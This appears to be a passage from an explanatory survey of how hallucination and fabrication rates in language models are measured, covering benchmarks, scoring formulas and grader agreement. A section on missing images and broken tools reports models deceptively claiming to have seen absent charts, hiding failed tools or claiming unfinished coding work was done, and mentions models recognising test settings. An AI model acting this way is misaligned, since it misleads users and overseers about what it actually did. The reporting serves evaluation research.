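difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Here P is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, based on measures such as page views, links and the length of its Wikipedia article. Q is the average difficulty of the three requested facts. Some facts are easier than others; an album's artist, for example, is usually better known than its record label. The constant α sets how sharply difficulty changes. If α were 4 and Q were 0.5, a question about an entity with a popularity of 0.9 would have a difficulty of 0.17, and one about an entity with a popularity of 0.1 would have a difficulty of 0.83. The benchmark then scales a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions.

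*KGHaluBench* gives an answer up to three points, one for each correct fact, and gives an abstention one point. Abstaining therefore yields a higher expected score when the expected number of correct facts is below one. An answer whose overview doesn't match the entity earns nothing, and the benchmark counts such failures separately from errors about individual facts. This helps to distinguish a model that has no information about a painting from one that can describe the painting but gets its date wrong. But a fact that the model leaves out also counts as incorrect, so a low score can reflect omission as well as invention.

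The correction makes scores fairer, but it doesn't prove that rarity causes fabrication. Popular entities differ from obscure ones in other ways, including how much the database records about them. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and vary how often the fact appears in the training data, but outsiders can't do this with commercial models.

### Hard questions and no tools

One objection to these tests is that their designers choose questions that models get wrong. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this and warns that most models score lower on v1.1 because it removed easy questions, not because the models got worse. Rates from these tests therefore overstate how often the same models would be wrong about everyday facts.

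How much SimpleQA overstates fabrication depends on the denominator. Suppose someone added 100 easy questions to every 100 in SimpleQA, and gpt-5-thinking answered all of the new ones correctly. Its wrong answers would fall from 40% to 20% of all questions and from 42% to 21% of attempts. They would remain 89% of misses, meaning questions the model either got wrong or declined, because correct answers don't count as misses. Leaving out questions that a model would answer correctly therefore doesn't inflate the rate per miss. That rate can still rise if the filter keeps questions that models guess at and discards those they would decline.

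The usual reply is that a question every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them, and easy questions no longer tell models apart. Jackson and colleagues also caution against applying their classification of models to questions of a different difficulty. This is a good defence of using the test to rank models, but it also means that the rates do not predict those in ordinary use. Even the ranking may be slightly unfair, because the models whose failures helped select the questions could be at a disadvantage against later models. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so the wording might also favour other models in its family.

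Designers keep most questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. When v1.1 launched, net scores on its public and private parts were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. That suggests the public questions had given no model much of an advantage, though they were still new.

A more basic objection is that many people now use models with a search tool, which ChatGPT has on by default. OpenAI replies that many requests from other companies' software reach its models without browsing, so errors from memory still affect real users. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even when a tool is available. A model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and one that misjudges its own knowledge may search needlessly or fail to search when it should. They suggest that models with little knowledge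 but a low hallucination rate could work well with tools, because they would hand over the questions they can't answer.

This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test it. Its instructions count a request for more context or tools as an abstention, which ends the question, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have searched, found the right page and reported it correctly.

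## Long answers checked claim by claim

A short factual question has one answer to mark, but a page of prose can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted about 35 facts in ChatGPT's average biography of a person, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on the whole text would not distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is entirely invented. Researchers therefore split long answers into claims and check each one.

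### One biography, step by step

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, lists false statements that language models have made about his own life. Suppose a model writes the following short biography, which contains two of them:

> Martin Monperrus, born in 1978, is a software researcher. He earned his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008 under Jean-Marc Jézéquel, then worked at TU Darmstadt. He wrote the excellent tool Astor and enjoys photography.

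A second model splits the text into claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone ("Martin Monperrus wrote Astor"). It drops claims that can't be checked, in this case the opinion that Astor is excellent. Eight claims remain: his birth year, his profession, the university, year and supervisor of his doctorate, the job in Darmstadt, the tool and the hobby. For each claim, a program searches Wikipedia or the web, and a model compares the claim with the results. Suppose the results support six claims, contradict his birth year by giving it as 1981, and contain no evidence for or against his hobby, photography.

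The last step is to turn the labels into a rate. The share of supported claims, called factual precision, is 6/8, or 75%. The error rate is 25% if claims that lack evidence count as errors and 12.5% if they don't. The higher figure is correct here because Monperrus says photography isn't one of his interests, but the search results alone could not have shown that.

### FActScore and LongFact

FActScore, the model for most later methods, has a simple definition:

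f(y) = supported claims in answer y / all claims in answer y

FActScore = average of f(y) over all prompts that the model answers

FActScore gives each answer the same weight, however long it is. If Wikipedia supports 5 of 10 claims in one biography and 45 of 50 in another, the score is 70%, although Wikipedia supports 83% of the claims overall. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

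"FActScore" evaluated biographies of 183 people written by three systems. A model split each biography into separate claims, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

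Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't give a fabrication rate. The freelancers could also label a claim irrelevant, and the published percentages imply that these claims counted as failures. About 16% of PerplexityAI's claims were irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results, and only about 12% were relevant but unsupported. About 10% of ChatGPT's claims were irrelevant, and about 32% were relevant but unsupported.

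A model can also raise its FActScore by writing less and sticking to what it knows best. LongFact, a test from 2024, addresses this. Its prompts, which a language model wrote, ask for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts. Its grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), sends up to five queries per claim to Google and judges the claim from the short extracts in the results. As Bang and colleagues explain, the final score combines precision with recall, a measure of whether the answer contains enough:

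precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

S is the number of supported claims, N is the total number of claims, and K is the number of supported claims a reader would want. An answer with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.9 but an F1@64 of 0.24. An answer with 80 claims, 64 of them supported, has a lower precision of 0.8 but an F1@64 of 0.89, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and the shorter answer contains only one.

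Actual results show the same effect. Among the models that Bang and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. F1@K is a sensible measure of how useful an answer is, but it doesn't show the fabrication rate, because a low score can result from either many errors or a short answer.

The choice of K also affects a model's score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) revised both methods. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), it sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the tested models' answers on a subject. A model's score can therefore change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

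### How splitting and padding change the score

The result depends on how the checker splits the text, as with the sentence about Haruki Murakami's supposed Nobel Prize. A careless checker can also miss errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and not a food critic, but a checker who extracts only "Babbage was a mathematician" finds no error.

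How answers are split into claims usually matters less when whole biographies are scored. Wanner and colleagues applied seven splitting methods to the same 6,000 biographies by 12 models and got averages of 20 to 44 claims per biography, depending on the method. One method, based on grammatical analysis, produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and gave an average FActScore of 24.1%. The other six gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. For GPT-4 alone, those six gave scores from 51.1% to 56.1%, and a five-point difference could reverse a close comparison if two laboratories split their answers differently. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that splitting mistakes don't count against the model being tested.

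*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence for splitting as mixed, because splitting can make checking more accurate but also introduces errors. It adds that a true claim can still mislead if readers infer more from it than it supports. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole. In more complex sentences, it checks the links between entities separately, then searches again for the parts it couldn't settle. It had the best average score of the methods compared, across five underlying models.

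Trivial claims can also dilute the error rate. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained the small model Mistral 7B to write uninformative biographies, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. When they trained it to repeat itself instead, it scored 78.0%. Its SAFE score also rose, from 61.7% to 84.8% with uninformative biographies and 80.6% with repetition.

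Their remedy is a filter that removes repeated claims and gives each remaining claim c a weight of −log P(c | h), where h is a trivial statement such as "this person exists". A claim that is certainly true of anyone has a probability of 1 and so a weight of 0. With the filter, the normal biographies scored 49.6% on FActScore, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. Few ordinary answers are as uninformative or repetitive as these, but a developer who trains a model to maximize factual precision could unintentionally make its answers more so.

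FActScore and SAFE try to verify every claim, even in texts full of advice or opinion. VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that reliable sources could confirm, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Other researchers have adopted VeriScore's checking procedure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses it with LongFact's prompts, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score for biographies doesn't necessarily predict its score for other long answers.

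Harder prompts have replaced some of the old ones. *HalluHard* reports that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% of claims on LongFact without searching the web. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) puts the leading models of the time at about 40% factual precision on Factory, a newer set of hand-checked prompts, so about 60% of their claims lacked support. Both figures are shares of claims, but the prompts and graders differ, so the gap is little evidence of a difference between the models.

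### When a search finds no evidence

Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them and lacked the relevant fact for another seven. One of those seven was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. The omission is fair evidence against the first claim, because Wikipedia would probably list a notable film role, but weak evidence against the second, because there is little reason for an encyclopedia to record every donation.

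Web search draws on more sources, but the extracts that SAFE reads may omit the decisive passage. *HalluHard* points out that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. *VeriFact* (2025) reduces the risk of missing evidence by storing complete web pages, which also lets later researchers check answers against the same evidence. It adds a list of facts that a good answer should include, so that recall doesn't depend only on length.

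Another remedy is a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *FactBench* (2024) goes beyond the labels "supported" and "unsupported", and reports closer agreement with human judges than earlier methods achieved. Wang and colleagues also label some claims as having insufficient information, but in their main experiment they merge these with the contradicted claims. When a published rate combines the two, readers can't tell how many claims were wrong and how many were just hard to find evidence on.

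Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided the problem by asking models about his own life. He gave each one the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself. His summary mentions 29 models, although his ranking lists 33. Thirteen made no factual errors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, Grok 4 made nine and the open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The errors included a false doctoral supervisor, jobs he never held and prizes he never won.

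His knowledge lets him catch false details that a search might miss, such as the photography hobby. But he published a count of errors for each model, not a rate, and the answers varied widely in length. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from gpt-5-nano, which made no errors. The test shows that a model can write an accurate biography of a little-known person, but one answer per model is too few to show how reliably it does so. A model that makes an error in half of its biographies has an even chance of writing one without errors.

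### HalluHard and conversations with sources

*HalluHard* tests models in conversations that are closer to professional use, where they have to cite sources for their claims. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half concern papers with more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

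After each of the first two answers, another model generates a natural follow-up question from the conversation, so every conversation has three answers. From each answer outside programming, the researchers sample up to five cited claims. A grader searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs. It then checks whether the reference exists exactly as cited and whether the source fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

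Under this rule, a claim fails if its reference gives the wrong year, even if the rest is correct, or if the source only partly supports the claim. The rate therefore includes garbled references and exaggerations as well as fabrications. The denominator excludes claims without a citation. In programming, one invented package, function or argument makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

The researchers tested two models at their default settings, each with and without web search. The first three columns show shares of cited claims, and the last shows shares of responses.

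| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

*HalluHard* reports an average rate across its four subjects. With search, it falls from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. This average combines three subjects scored by claim with one scored by response. Across the three scored by claim, the average falls from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate was slightly higher with search for Opus 4.5 in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking in law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced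 all of those tested.

Search reduced faulty references much more than it reduced misreporting of sources. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. Subtracting these figures from the total rates gives the share of claims that cited a genuine source but misreported it. That share hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, at 47.2% without search and 46.2% with it, but fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus 4.5.

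One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often. Part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading them more carefully.

Hallucination rates rose later in conversations about law, research and medicine. *HalluHard* attributes this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers on research reappeared in later ones. This supports the explanation, but follow-up questions may also be harder because they are more specific. Researchers could separate the two effects by correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up. The rate fell in programming, apparently because conversations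 moved from broad requests to small fixes.

More reasoning didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Longer reasoning also produced answers with more claims and references, which created more chances for error.

### From claims to whole answers

Someone who reads a long answer may want to know how likely it is to contain any error at all. If each claim is wrong with probability p, it is right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so

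probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 2% per claim, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error. The chance rises quickly with length:

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 35 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 16.1% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 86.7% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 97.5% | more than 99.9% |

By the same formula, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.15%, or one claim in 680, for only 5% of 35-claim biographies to contain an error.

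Real errors are not independent, however, and they cluster in some answers while others have none. ChatGPT's biographies were much less accurate for obscure people, and Min and colleagues found that errors were more common towards the end of a text, partly because an early mistake leads to others. A model that gives someone the wrong profession, for example, may go on to invent a matching employer and awards.

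As in the earlier example of ten answers with 70 claims, clustering lowers the share of answers with an error but not the rate per claim. When all answers have the same length,

share of answers with an error = n × p / m

where m is the average number of errors in an answer that has any. For ten claims at 2%, independent errors give an m of about 1.1. If errors come in groups of four, only 5% of answers contain one, and if every faulty answer is wrong throughout, only 2% do.

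The original formula becomes inaccurate when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose nine in ten answers are about famous people and contain no errors, while the tenth is about an obscure person and has a 20% error rate per claim. The overall error rate per claim is still 2%, but only 8.9% of ten-claim answers contain an error, about half of what the formula predicts. However, a ten-claim answer about an obscure person has an 89% chance of containing an error.

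If a provider published both rates and the average number of claims per answer, readers could calculate m and see how strongly errors cluster, as long as both rates counted the same errors. OpenAI gives both kinds of rate for GPT-5, but it counts minor and major errors in the per-claim rate and only major ones in the per-answer rate.

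## Tests with a supplied document, and with the answer missing

A claim may be true even if a web search finds no evidence for it. Grounded tests avoid this problem by giving the model a document and checking its answer only against that document. Even a true statement fails if the document doesn't support it, which suits organisations that want answers only from their own files.

### Summaries of a supplied article

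Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, has run a public leaderboard of grounded summaries since 2023. Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarise it without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. The summary may be at most 20% as long as the article. A classifier called HHEM, also a Vectara product, scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

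hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / all summaries produced

Vectara counts whole summaries rather than individual claims. It excludes refusals from the calculation, so it also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its launch ranking of the top 25 included only models that summarised at least 95%.

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, so Vectara replaced the articles. The new set has 7,731 articles instead of 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a manual on how a processor's pins control its startup. Fabrication rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer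 models have since succeeded these.

Vectara changed both the articles and the wording of the instruction, so the rise doesn't mean that the models got worse. In the new set, rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and they generally rose with article length. Long articles may be harder to follow, but the limit on summary length could also contribute. A 500-word article allows a 100-word summary, while a 10,000-word article allows a 2,000-word summary, with many more claims that could be wrong. A rate per claim would help separate the two explanations.

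Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both. High hallucination rates make such products look necessary, which is a reason for caution about the overall level of the rates. That level also depends on the classifier's errors. There is less reason for caution about the ranking, since Vectara has no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's. Outsiders can't check the scores because the articles are private.

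A summary can also be faithful because it contains almost nothing. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, therefore marks answers in two stages. Judges first reject any answer that doesn't properly address the user's request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. Three models from different companies act as judges, and the benchmark averages their scores, because a judge may favour answers from its own family of models. An answer can fail at either stage, so subtracting a FACTS score from 100% doesn't give a fabrication rate.

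### Questions with no answer in the documents

A trap question is about something that doesn't exist or isn't in the supplied document. Any specific answer is fabricated, and the only correct reply is that the information is missing. The grader therefore doesn't have to separate fabrications from statements the document supports, as they would with a summary. The question about Storyhouse, the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore, is a trap question without a document.

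Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that generates documents from known facts. A program invents people, companies and properties, stores the facts about them in a database, and uses templates to turn these facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three, as in a real company's files. No language model writes the documents. Because the database contains every answer, a program can mark the replies without a model as judge.

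About a tenth of RIKER's original questions are traps with no answer in the documents. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in them. These names are left over from the pool that supplied the real ones, so they look equally plausible. Others ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. A model that answers with the deposit from a different lease has still fabricated, because the figure has no basis in the lease in question.

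RIKER's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong. In the first study, GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a rate of 0% with about 32,000 tokens of documents. This result rested on about 11 trap questions, each asked eight times. Repetition shows how much a model's answers vary, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions. Roig therefore gave ten models a larger test with four sets of 150 trap questions. GLM-4.5's rate was 2.1%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba, was 19.9%, compared with 40.9% on the original 11. (The paper's text places this larger test at 128,000 tokens, but its token counts imply 32,000.)

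### Longer documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 35 models whose weights are public and 172 billion tokens of text. The study varied the length of the context, all the text a model receives at once. The table gives each selected model's lowest fabrication rate across all settings, as a share of trap questions.

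| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%. The published percentages are consistent with 126 trap questions asked eight times each, in which case GLM 4.5's rate would be 12 fabricated answers out of 1,008. The median model's rate at this length was about 26%. All these figures slightly understate fabrication because Roig picked each model's best setting after seeing the results. GLM 4.5's rate was 1.88% at the setting where its overall accuracy was highest.

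No model had a fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the study tested only 11 of its 35 models at that length. Five of the seven models with rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were not tested there. The study also included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the result doesn't establish a minimum rate for models in general. The evidence that longer contexts increase fabrication is stronger. All 11 models had a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although the increases ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 60.

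A model that always abstained would have a fabrication rate of zero, so Roig also reports grounding, the share of questions answerable from a single document that the model gets right. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost equal grounding scores, 91.5% and 90.2%, but their best fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. They would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

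Model size was a poor predictor of fabrication. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had lowest fabrication rates of 40.0%, 49.5% and 26.5%, respectively. Hardware made little difference except for DeepSeek V3.1, which fabricated answers to 14.4% of trap questions on AMD servers and 6.4% on Nvidia servers. Roig suspects that an older version of the software running the model caused the difference, which would mean that a published rate can depend on software users never see.

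### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and companies often choose this setting for factual work. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Overall accuracy was best at 0 in 54 of the combinations, but fabrication was lowest at 0 in only 42 and at one of the higher settings in the other 48. Roig concludes that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

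The figures don't support that conclusion, because they compare one setting with the best of three others. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23. A temperature of zero had the lowest rate in 42. If one setting has to be chosen in advance, zero may well be the safest of the four for avoiding fabrication, even though another setting often does slightly better. The differences were usually small. For overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about two percentage points.

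A temperature of zero had a clearer drawback in long contexts, where models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.1% of its replies at 128,000 tokens with a temperature of 0, but in only 2.1% with a temperature of 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the share fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. This is probably because a model that always picks the most probable token can't break out of a repeating pattern. Such replies leave the user without an answer, though they aren't fabrications. Raising the temperature can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier study, it almost eliminated GLM 4.6's endless replies at 200,000 tokens but lowered its accuracy from 37% to 27%.

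### Missing images and broken tools

A trap question asks about something missing from a document that the model can otherwise read. Developers can also remove the whole input or disable a tool the model needs. OpenAI did both for GPT-5's system card. In one test, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. A model that still describes a chart is inventing its contents and implying that it saw an image. OpenAI classed 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

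OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intends to mislead. In browsing tasks with broken tools, the deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In coding tasks, deception includes claiming to have finished work that the model didn't do. When these tasks had an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome, such as missing network access, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking.

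The improvement followed training on very similar situations. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, removed important content from requests, and made tools fail or return error codes. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. This shows that training can greatly reduce such fabrications, but the tests are weaker evidence about situations unlike those in training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable, unclear or based on false premises, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, modestly more than o3's 44%.

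OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

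These ratios are good evidence of improvement, but not of a low rate. A tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The ratios also can't extend the series that began with o3, because the definition of failure has changed. A model that answers from memory without telling the user it didn't search fails the newer test, even if every fact in its answer is correct.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that a situation is artificial. In a separate simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI excluded those cases and found that Astra still had fewer serious failures. That check didn't cover the broken-search test, so it is only indirect evidence about that test.

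### Impossible coding requests

A request can rest on a false premise even when nothing is missing from the input. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models with public weights 270 coding requests that nobody could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible software that doesn't exist. A few contained a misspelled name or a familiar problem with an unusual twist, and the right response was to correct the name or solve the changed problem.

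The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correctly spelled package. To check whether models that refused were simply cautious, Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 similar requests that were possible. The models refused in only one of their 1,547 responses to these.

One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package that loads settings into a JavaScript program. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The name came from the user, but the model invented everything else about the package. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake. An attacker could register the name and wait for developers to run the command, which would install the attacker's code.

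The next table gives the share of impossible requests that produced a hallucination. The last column is a subset of the one before it and covers packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
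| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better on invented software. A likely explanation is that textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, while no text mentions that a particular package was never published. To refuse, the model has to infer that the package doesn't exist from not recognizing its name. Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, because a misspelling is visible in the request. Dasu and colleagues ran the smaller models in compressed form, so the differences between larger and smaller models may not be due to size alone.

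The hallucination rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64% for requests presented as examples for internal documentation and 43% for those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap, but the wordings ranked in the same order by hallucination rate after adjusting for the type of task.

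The 54% hallucination rate includes responses in which a model warned that a package might not exist but then wrote code for it anyway. Without these responses, the rate would be about 44%. Counting them makes sense for a tool that runs code automatically, but a careful human reader might heed the warning.

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate, 23%, and was by far the best of the large models at spotting invented software. But on 28 of the 361 requests, 20 of them impossible, it used its entire output allowance on reasoning and never answered. Dasu and colleagues counted those 20 as hallucinations, although an empty reply contains no fabrication. This added about five percentage points to the model's rate.

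### Why a model's results differ between tests

The rates in these tests have different denominators, and each test exposes a different weakness.

| Test | Correct response | Denominator | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's summaries | Summarise only what the article contains | Summaries produced | Adding to or distorting a text the model has |
| RIKER's trap questions | State that the information is missing | Trap questions | Answering when the documents contain nothing relevant |
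| OpenAI's missing images and broken tools | Admit that the image or tool is unavailable | Replies | Hiding a failure to see, search or finish |
| Impossible coding requests | Refuse or correct the request | Impossible requests | Accepting a false premise |

DeepSeek V3.2 was among the best models on Vectara's new leaderboard, close behind the leader, which hallucinated in 3.3% of summaries. But it hallucinated on 53% of the impossible coding requests. Vectara also placed one of IBM's Granite 4 models near the top, while the three Granite 4 models in Roig's larger study fabricated answers to at least 43%, 53% and 78% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens. Hard questions inflate some of these rates, but the tasks also differ in kind. A model summarising an article always has material to work with and can avoid fabrication by keeping close to the article's wording. A model facing a trap question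 has to conclude that none of a hundred or more documents contains the answer, even though the question implies that one does.

GPT-5 hallucinated in more than 10% of Vectara's summaries, although OpenAI had successfully trained it to admit when an image or tool was missing. A model that reasons at length might connect facts in ways the article doesn't, which Vectara's instruction forbids. This could explain why several reasoning models did poorly, but Vectara didn't test that explanation.

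Trap rates in particular say little about ordinary use without one more number, the share of users' questions that have no answer in the documents. If s is that share, a is the fabrication rate on such questions and b is the rate on answerable ones, then

fabrication rate over all questions = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model fabricates answers to 25% of unanswerable questions and 1% of answerable ones. If 2% of questions are unanswerable, the overall fabrication rate is about 1.5%, and about a third of the fabrications come from unanswerable questions. If 20% are unanswerable, as might happen when employees search an incomplete archive, the overall rate is 5.8%, and most of the fabrications come from unanswerable questions.

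## How far graders and samples can be trusted

Every fabrication rate so far depends on the grader and the sample of prompts as well as on the model. A grader that misses fabrications makes the rate too low, and one that flags sound answers makes it too high. A small or unusual sample can cause an error in either direction. Researchers can measure these errors and largely correct for them.

### How well people agree

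Human labels are the usual standard for judging a grader, so it matters how often people agree with one another. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two people each pick 10% of answers at random and call them fabricated, they will still agree on 82% of all answers. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

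Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people in the example agreed on 90% of answers, their kappa would be only 0.44.

Annotators agree most when they are given the correct answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the replies of 17 models with verified answers and evidence, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Kappa was 0.81 in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), where annotators started from reference answers but could search elsewhere if those were not enough. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three experienced annotators labelled conversations between real users and chatbots, and a version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.59. Such conversations seldom come with verified answers, though the studies differ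 in other ways too.

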